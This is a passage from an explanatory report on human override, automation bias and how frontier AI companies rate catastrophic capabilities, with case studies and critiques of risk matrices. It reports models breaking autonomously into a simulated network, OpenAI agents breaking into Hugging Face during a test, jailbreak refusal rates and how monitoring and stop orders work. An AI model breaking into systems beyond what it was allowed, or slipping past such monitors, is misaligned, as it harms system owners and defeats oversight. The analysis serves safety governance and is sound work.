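A stop button, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives as an example, helps mainly with the last two. Waymo's remote assistants could get most stuck cars moving during the San Francisco blackout, but they did not have time to help all of them.

### How modest weaknesses add up

Suppose each condition holds in 90% of failures. If the conditions are independent of each other, the person prevents the harm in

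0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59% of failures. To reach 90% overall, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. With each condition met 90% of the time, the true figure could be as low as 50% if the conditions always fail in different emergencies, or as high as 90% if they always fail together. The failures probably overlap to some extent. For example, a tired driver notices the problem late and so has less time to respond.

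Human override is less likely to prevent harm when the person and the AI tend to fail in the same cases. Fog, for example, can blind a car's camera and its driver at the same moment. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers correlated errors the most dangerous kind, for instance when people defer to an AI that is wrong. An overseer who does well when the AI is working may therefore do much worse when it fails, which is when override is needed.

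### How quickly drivers take over

Most of the evidence about how long people take to override automation comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a warning or a visible hazard to the driver's first response, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds.

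Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to drivers' takeover time. Drivers were about a second faster when they had already taken over once, so experiments that repeat the task make people look quicker than they would be in their first real emergency.

The slowest drivers matter more than the average, because they are the most likely to crash. A few people take far longer to react than the rest, and the averages leave out anyone who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

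In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. The studies they compared recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds' notice before they have to take control. Researchers often use seven seconds, which may not be enough for many people. On average, the recommended notice left drivers about six seconds after their first response, which itself took less than half that time. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

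Nearly all the studies in the 2019 analysis used simulators, and results in real cars can be quite different. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers.

A quick response does not end the danger immediately. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied drivers on real roads who were supervising systems that steer and control speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds.

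Brakes need time to work, so these figures do not mean that the drivers made things worse. But a plan that allows time only for the driver to react allows too little. The data also include only drivers who took over, so they can't show how often people fail to notice a hazard at all.

### People who check an AI's advice

Someone who reviews a diagnosis or a piece of code usually has minutes instead of seconds, but still misses many errors. One reason is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

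| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong.

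AI training does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The physicians whose version contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who got error-free suggestions.

Programmers have similar trouble with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent and decided when each piece of work was finished. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and the researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers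 found more defects, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

The participants who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as the others (10.8 minutes against 5.8), and they spent more of that time not typing. A company that judges reviewers by how much they click and type could therefore reward the wrong people.

Whether people correct an AI's mistakes also depends on how much work it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. People will probably use an override less if it requires a form and a supervisor's signature than if it takes a single click.

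*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. The mammogram experiment is an exception, so organisations shouldn't assume that professional pride will protect their own experts from automation bias.

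According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces overreliance, but people prefer designs that don't require this. Another option is to have a person do the work and the AI check it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* argues that an AI adviser's errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, so even an imperfect adviser can catch some of those lapses. This arrangement only works where people can still do the job themselves.

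### Why rare failures are the hardest to catch

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people get worse at spotting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they spend longer watching for it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with monitoring, the part of the job they do worst. It also gives them less practice at the work they would have to take over. People can therefore become worse at stepping in as a system becomes more reliable.

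Vigilance may fade quickly. In the coding experiment, people who had just seen the agent fail visibly caught the hidden defect in the next task in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference between defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after, but the pattern fits what is known about attention.

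False alarms make the problem worse. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, which is mildly reassuring if large errors also do the most harm.

Suppose a reviewer performs equally well with an AI that gets one case in 1,000 wrong. In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 10 errors. The reviewer catches about four of them and objects to about 1,000 correct results. Fewer than one objection in 200 is justified, so the reviewer or the reviewer's boss will probably conclude that objecting is a waste of time. If the AI were wrong in one case out of five, more than half of the same reviewer's objections would be justified.

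### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel as the backup. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) reconstructed the events from official reports, company documents and news coverage.

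| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detects Herzberg, but its classification switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds before | It treats her as a stationary object and alters the car's path slightly |
| 1.2 seconds before | It identifies an emergency, but a function meant to prevent false alarms delays any action by one second |
| 0.2 seconds before | An alarm alerts the operator |
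| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had not designed its system to brake hard once a crash was imminent, because it assumed that the operator would intervene. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

The operator had been looking down for about a third of the trip, and her phone was streaming a TV show. But the alarm came too late to help even an attentive driver. The average driver in the 2019 analysis needed 2.72 seconds to respond, so an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have been too late as well. The only protection left was for the operator to spot the pedestrian without help from the car.

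Uber had made the operator less likely to intervene in time. Its cars had driven this circuit about 50,000 times, which must have made it monotonous. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one. Shifts lasted around eight hours, and nothing monitored whether operators were watching the road. According to Macrae, staff also had no power to halt the tests if they saw a safety problem. The operator made a serious mistake, but Uber had removed the other safeguards against such a mistake.

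### The pilots in the hazard rating

Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots and wrote it into a formal hazard rating. The 737 MAX had flight control software called MCAS, which followed fixed rules and was not AI. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed it was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

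Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. American rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The assumption about pilots therefore helped to justify a single-sensor design, which depended more on pilots to correct a fault.

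Boeing tested how pilots responded to the nose-down movement alone. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that the simulations had left out the other alarms a failed sensor could set off. The pilots on the two flights also had to deal with a shaking control column and warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the outcome as catastrophic.

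Different conditions failed on the two flights. The Lion Air captain noticed the nose dropping and pulled it back up more than 20 times, but the crew did not understand the cause, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and cut power to the motor that was moving the tail. By then, the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel to correct the tail's position.

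The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew survived the same fault on the same aircraft, with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Someone who looked only at that flight might have concluded that the backup worked.

A rating that takes credit for human rescue should therefore rest on a test of that rescue. The test needs typical users, realistic distractions and failures that participants don't expect. It also needs enough people. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm, which is the standard for the best of the three main controllability classes, a carmaker would need about 300 drivers in a row to succeed, because

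0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

For the 90% class, 29 drivers would be enough. If a company can't run such a test, it should assume that nobody will step in. The coding experiment shows that asking supervisors how confident they feel is no substitute for the test.

### When oversight gives false assurance

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against mandatory human oversight in 2022, after surveying 41 policies on government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, so oversight becomes a rubber stamp. Worse, he says, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed software and shift the blame from the agencies and developers who chose it to the staff who use it.

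An example with invented figures shows how a safeguard can do harm this way. Suppose an agency would reject any benefit system that wrongly refuses more than 50 people a year. The software alone would wrongly refuse 100, but the agency expects its officers to catch 60 of these errors, so it approves the system. In practice they catch 20, and 80 people are wrongly refused benefits. If the agency had not expected this oversight, it would have rejected the software, although officers working alone would have made mistakes too.

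The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits Green's point about blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed reply in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They accept much of the criticism and warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they think organisations can design it better. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less frequent and less severe, so having a person present isn't enough. They also say organisations must explicitly assign the role and train people for it.

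Their framework divides oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient, while a developer looks for a decline in accuracy across thousands of reports and a compliance officer can order retraining. The developer and compliance officer don't need to catch individual errors, let alone within seconds. They might find a pattern that no single radiologist could see, although too late for the first patients it affected.

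A simpler reply to Green is that imperfect oversight still prevents some harm. In the example, the officers spared 20 people a wrongful refusal. That is a good reason to keep the officers, but it does not justify approving the software on the assumption that they will catch 60 errors.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, and to show that a particular form of oversight works before they rely on it. He does not want to remove people from decisions, and Gaube and colleagues' definition requires similar evidence, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. But Gaube and colleagues have not yet shown that their proposed framework reduces harm. Until someone does, Green's demand for proof seems the better default for systems that could seriously hurt people.

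### Where override matters little

For some products, it hardly matters whether anyone can step in. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a master's thesis (Williams, 2021), rates AI systems on four factors that affect whether a person can intervene in time: the delay before an output takes effect, how easily people can observe the system, how often someone pays attention to it, and how easily they can correct a failure. The table compares a robot vacuum cleaner with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users manipulated it into posting hate speech.

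| | Robot vacuum | Tay |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds | Seconds |
| Observability (0–5) | 3 | 1 |
| Human attention | Every few weeks | Every few minutes |
| Correctability (0–5) | 5 | 2 |
| Worst damage expected | About $200 | Loss of reputation |

The vacuum got far less attention than Tay, and a person would rarely be quick enough to stop it from knocking something over. This is acceptable because the expected damage is small and the owner can switch the robot off and sweep the floor by hand. For Tay, Williams recommends that a person check each post before it goes out, so no one has to react within seconds.

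The vacuum's low rating is reliable only if the rater has thought of everything it could do. Williams adds in a footnote that a similar robot got tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. This was more harm than was predicted in the thesis. Because she was asleep, a stop button could not have prevented it, but a brush that stops by itself when it jams might have.

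## How do frontier AI companies rate catastrophic failures?

Engineers can rate a car's steering because they know what it is for and can list the ways it might go wrong. Similarly, Boston and colleagues could give an auditing agent's errors one of four levels because they knew its job. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have no such list because the same model might plan a holiday, check a patient's medicines and manage a company's servers. Its worst failure depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with which tools.

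Misuse adds to the list. Unlike a steering motor, a model can do harm without malfunctioning, for example by helping someone attack a hospital's computers. Some companies therefore separate deliberate misuse from hazards that arise from the model's own behaviour, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

Frontier AI companies start from a few extreme harms and ask whether a model is capable enough to cause them. A *capability threshold* is the point at which a model would pose a severe risk without strong new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, compares the policies of 12 companies, eight of which set conditions for halting development.

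This approach resembles the US military's software table, which replaces the probability of failure with the software's power to act. The companies assume the harm would be catastrophic and don't estimate how often it would happen. That is understandable, because unprecedented harm has no past cases from which to calculate a rate. The drawback is that two models with the same capability get the same level even if one is much more likely to misbehave.

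### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks and rates a risk only if it is severe, plausible, measurable and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI tracks three areas and sets two levels in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
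|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Does the same against many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
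| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Automates AI research fully |

OpenAI says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage before any customer has used it.

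OpenAI assigns a level based on automated tests and expert assessments. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what the company calls catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, gave examples of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, about the same scale as OpenAI's definition. The thresholds now cover help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

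Whether a model reaches the research threshold can depend on how one reads the wording. A model reaches it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified in the policy's change log that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Researchers could get twice as much done without capabilities improving twice as fast, for example if they ran short of chips.

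Anthropic publishes its evidence in Risk Reports, which are meant to quantify the risk from all its deployed models. But in February 2026 the company acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed the research threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

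Anthropic's safeguards depend on the threat. Its 2024 plans to stop people using its models to make weapons combined software that checks requests and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone finds a way around the protections. To prevent theft of the model, more than one person would have to authorise access to it. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 26 May 2026 and revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

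Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets *critical capability levels* for severe risks, covering weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. Early-warning tests show when a model may be approaching a level. Staff then analyse the risk more broadly and decide explicitly whether it is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). If a model reaches a level, the company strengthens its protection against theft and misuse and reviews a safety case before release.

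Google DeepMind describes these measures as proportionate to severity. In April 2026 it added *tracked capability levels* in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports this change but describes the new governance section as thin.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026. By 7 August, the company could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, was Critical, and it treated that doubt as enough reason to act. By contrast, a department that doesn't know an answer on Canada's questionnaire gives it the lowest score. OpenAI's rule is better when the possible harm is this large.

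A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it passes either of two tests:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of attacks on known flaws. Its training data might have included some of the answers, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in browser software that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also found ways to take control of a computer through a hardened browser and to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

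On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's launch two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

During those weeks, OpenAI held back part of Astra's training while it isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet. It initially limited the public version's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

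That is a big improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each of ten attempts had an independent 91.5% chance of being refused, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that has refused one version of a request may well refuse the next. Still, the figure shows why OpenAI also uses separate software to detect misuse and imposes stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

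### What the British test adds

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two Astra models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), found that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

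The conditions matter for interpreting these results:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended.
- The network was hardened, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in.

The last condition makes the result more impressive, but the other three made the attack easier than one on a real company through the public version would be. The test measured what the models can do, which OpenAI's level is supposed to reflect, but did not measure how well the safeguards work.

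The result fits OpenAI's second test well, because the models had to find their own route into a hardened target. But the evidence comes from one network, so it doesn't show how the models would do on others. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which means, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on that network is at least 78%. The institute sees the results as a sign that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April 2026.

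*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by the security company Irregular, has more mixed findings. It includes a set of challenges on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are an imperfect guide. Astra's failure on the elite challenges is consistent with its Critical rating, because OpenAI's tests don't require a model to defeat every target. But it suggests that a model can reach OpenAI's highest level and still have a lot of room to become more dangerous. Because the scale stops at Critical, it can't distinguish a model that just reaches that level from a far more dangerous one. The car standard's severity scale has the same limit.

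### Stopping a model in time

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. A rating that is too low can therefore lead a company to skip the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake.

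OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step, and more powerful automated investigators examine anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

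By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Adding the three steps gives

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes

which is well below the 5 hours and 18 minutes of the fastest British run. But an attacker can steal data long before it controls a whole network, and later models will probably be faster. The clock also starts only when the monitoring notices something. The default is a good one, though, because the activity stops unless staff can show that it is harmless.

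### Handing a request to a weaker model

A public model needs a fallback that works without waiting for staff. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, the model's safeguards provided one by sending some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). In April, Anthropic had restricted a model of the same class because of its hacking ability.

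Switching to a weaker model degrades the service instead of shutting it off. Suppose a student asks how a well-known computer virus spread, and the safeguard wrongly flags the question as dangerous. The weaker model can probably still answer well enough, whereas a refusal would leave the student with nothing. Because a false alarm does so little harm, the company can make the safeguard more sensitive.

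Switching to a weaker model doesn't help when the safeguard fails to recognise a dangerous request, and the weaker model must be safe enough to receive the requests the safeguard does recognise. Switching can also disadvantage people who defend networks, since their questions often resemble an attacker's. A company should tell users when it has switched models, so that they don't mistake the weaker model's answer for the best one available.

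OpenAI handles a different problem, in which Astra itself seems to be doing something its user did not authorise. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the monitor may pause the task and ask the user to review the action. When other software runs the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. Asking the user makes sense if the model has misunderstood its instructions, but would be useless against a user who wanted the attack.

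### Where three states draw the line

The companies' frameworks are voluntary, but they have helped shape the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A cyberattack that an AI carried out alone and that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, acknowledges that the company's two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

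California's definition also covers fewer causes of harm. The harm must come from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control. If a criminal closely directed the AI in such an attack, the deaths might not count. OpenAI's Critical level covers attacks with or without close human direction.

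New York's legislature originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments largely adopted California's definitions. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at about the same time.

California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Companies must also report incidents that fall short of a catastrophe. In California, these include a loss of control that injures one person, so regulators may hear about smaller failures before a larger one happens.

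Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Until then, these state laws rely mostly on publication, reports and fines. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a safety framework and a much smaller share for the largest.

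### Can a company rate itself?

The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, praises OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but it objects that OpenAI chose the threshold, wrote the scale and did the assessment, so outsiders can't tell how "Critical" compares with another developer's levels. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar weakness because it relies mainly on internal judgement.

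Companies can also change the rules. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with commitments that depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, points out that when OpenAI adopted the framework, it had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI worked out many of the details when Astra was almost ready.

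There are good reasons for flexibility. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late because its staff needed the time to do them properly, and it later extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A rule isn't worth keeping if it rewards punctual but poor tests. Anthropic (2026) also argues that one company may not be able to achieve some safeguards alone, and that the world could be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. Flexibility can also make the rules stricter, as when OpenAI extended its monitoring in August.

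But these arguments support different kinds of change. A better test improves the rating, whereas a weaker safeguard for the same capability means the company accepts more risk. The competitive argument is also hard to limit, because every company can make it about the others. Outsiders need to see which kind of change a company is making. California helps by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

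Outside assessors can also make a misleading rating harder to sustain. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. However, both companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily and still decide what to release.

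Companies could keep most of the flexibility by freezing the rules only for models already in training or testing. They could revise a threshold for later models whenever they learned something new, but they would need an outside reviewer's approval to relax it for a current model.

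## How can a severity rating mislead?

Outside reviewers can stop a company from bending its own rules, but the rating method itself can also produce a wrong rating. The most common method is the *risk matrix*, a table with classes of probability on one side, classes of severity on the other and a rating in each cell. Singapore's two questions produce a matrix with four cells.

### When the smaller risk gets the higher rating

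Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company counts a probability above 0.5 as high and a severity above 50, on a scale of 100, as high. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 60 lands in the top cell. A risk with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 100 lands below it, because its probability counts as low. But the expected harm is

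0.6 × 60 = 36 for the risk in the top cell

0.45 × 100 = 45 for the risk below it

so the company would deal with the smaller risk first.

The errors get worse when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose each hazard's probability is 0.75 minus a hundredth of its severity. The company uses the same cut-offs and rates a hazard medium if its probability or its severity is high, but not both.

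| Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10 | Medium | 6.5 |
| 0.35 | 40 | Low | 14 |
| 0.15 | 60 | Medium | 9 |

Every hazard rated low here carries more risk than every hazard rated medium, so tossing a coin would rank them better. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. The pattern is probably common, because people work hardest to prevent the worst events.

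In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer (a rank correlation of −0.81). The largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest, but the matrix did not put any real infection in the wrong category. They got a reversal only when they added invented infections that fitted the same pattern. So Cox's worst case is possible, but it may not be typical.

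The car scheme's roughly logarithmic classes do not prevent reversals either. Take two faults that could kill someone:

- A braking fault is dangerous in situations that make up 9% of driving time, and 9% of drivers would fail to avoid the harm. Its scores are S3, E3 and C2, which give a B.
- A steering fault is dangerous in 2% of driving time, and 12% of drivers would fail to avoid the harm. Its scores are S3, E3 and C3, which give a C.

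Once the part has failed, the chance of harm is 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81% for the braking fault and 0.02 × 0.12 = 0.24% for the steering fault. The braking fault has the lower rating but is more than three times as likely to hurt someone.

Some matrices are also coloured inconsistently. According to JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the papers in one review had matrices in which some red cells stood for less risk than some yellow ones. Careful colouring fixes that, but each cell still covers the same range of risks.

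*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the classes with numerical ranges and probability distributions. This works well where there are good records, as there are for blood. For a new AI system, the ranges may be so wide that they overlap, which is still useful to know. If the chance of harm is between 0.2% and 2% for one fault and between 0.1% and 0.5% for another, nobody can yet say which is worse, and rating one B and the other C would hide that uncertainty.

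### When a nuisance outranks a deadly fault

*Failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, goes wrong because it multiplies ranks. The method dates from 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. A team lists the ways a part or a production step could fail, then gives each one three scores from 1 to 10:

- *severity*, from barely noticeable to life-threatening,
- *occurrence*, which is how often the cause arises,
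- *detection*, where 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the fault.

The team multiplies the scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, and traditionally deals with the highest numbers first. In a joint handbook announced in June 2019, the American car industry association (AIAG, 2019) and its German counterpart replaced this number with an *action priority* of high, medium or low. Teams look up the priority in a table that gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. If the priority is high, they must improve the design or the checks, or explain in writing why the existing measures are enough.

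The priorities below come from the table as reproduced in Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*.

| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly but rare | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
| Minor nuisance | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 | Low |
| Deadly and more common | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
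| Moderate, rare, hard to detect | 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |

The old method ranks the nuisance above the rare deadly fault. The scores only put faults in order, but multiplying them treats a threat to life as five times as bad as a fault customers hardly notice.

The revision clearly separates the two faults that score 100, but it rates both the rare deadly fault and the nuisance low. A team that followed only the table might do nothing about either. The older manual guarded against this by telling teams to pay attention to every fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score (Quality Digest, 2020). Companies would do well to keep that rule.

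Barsalou also compared the methods on 10,000 random combinations of scores. The new table rated 3,199 of them high priority. Of these, 249 had a risk priority number below 100, so a company that acted only on numbers of 100 or more would have ignored them. The proportion could be quite different in a factory, because the scores of real faults are not random.

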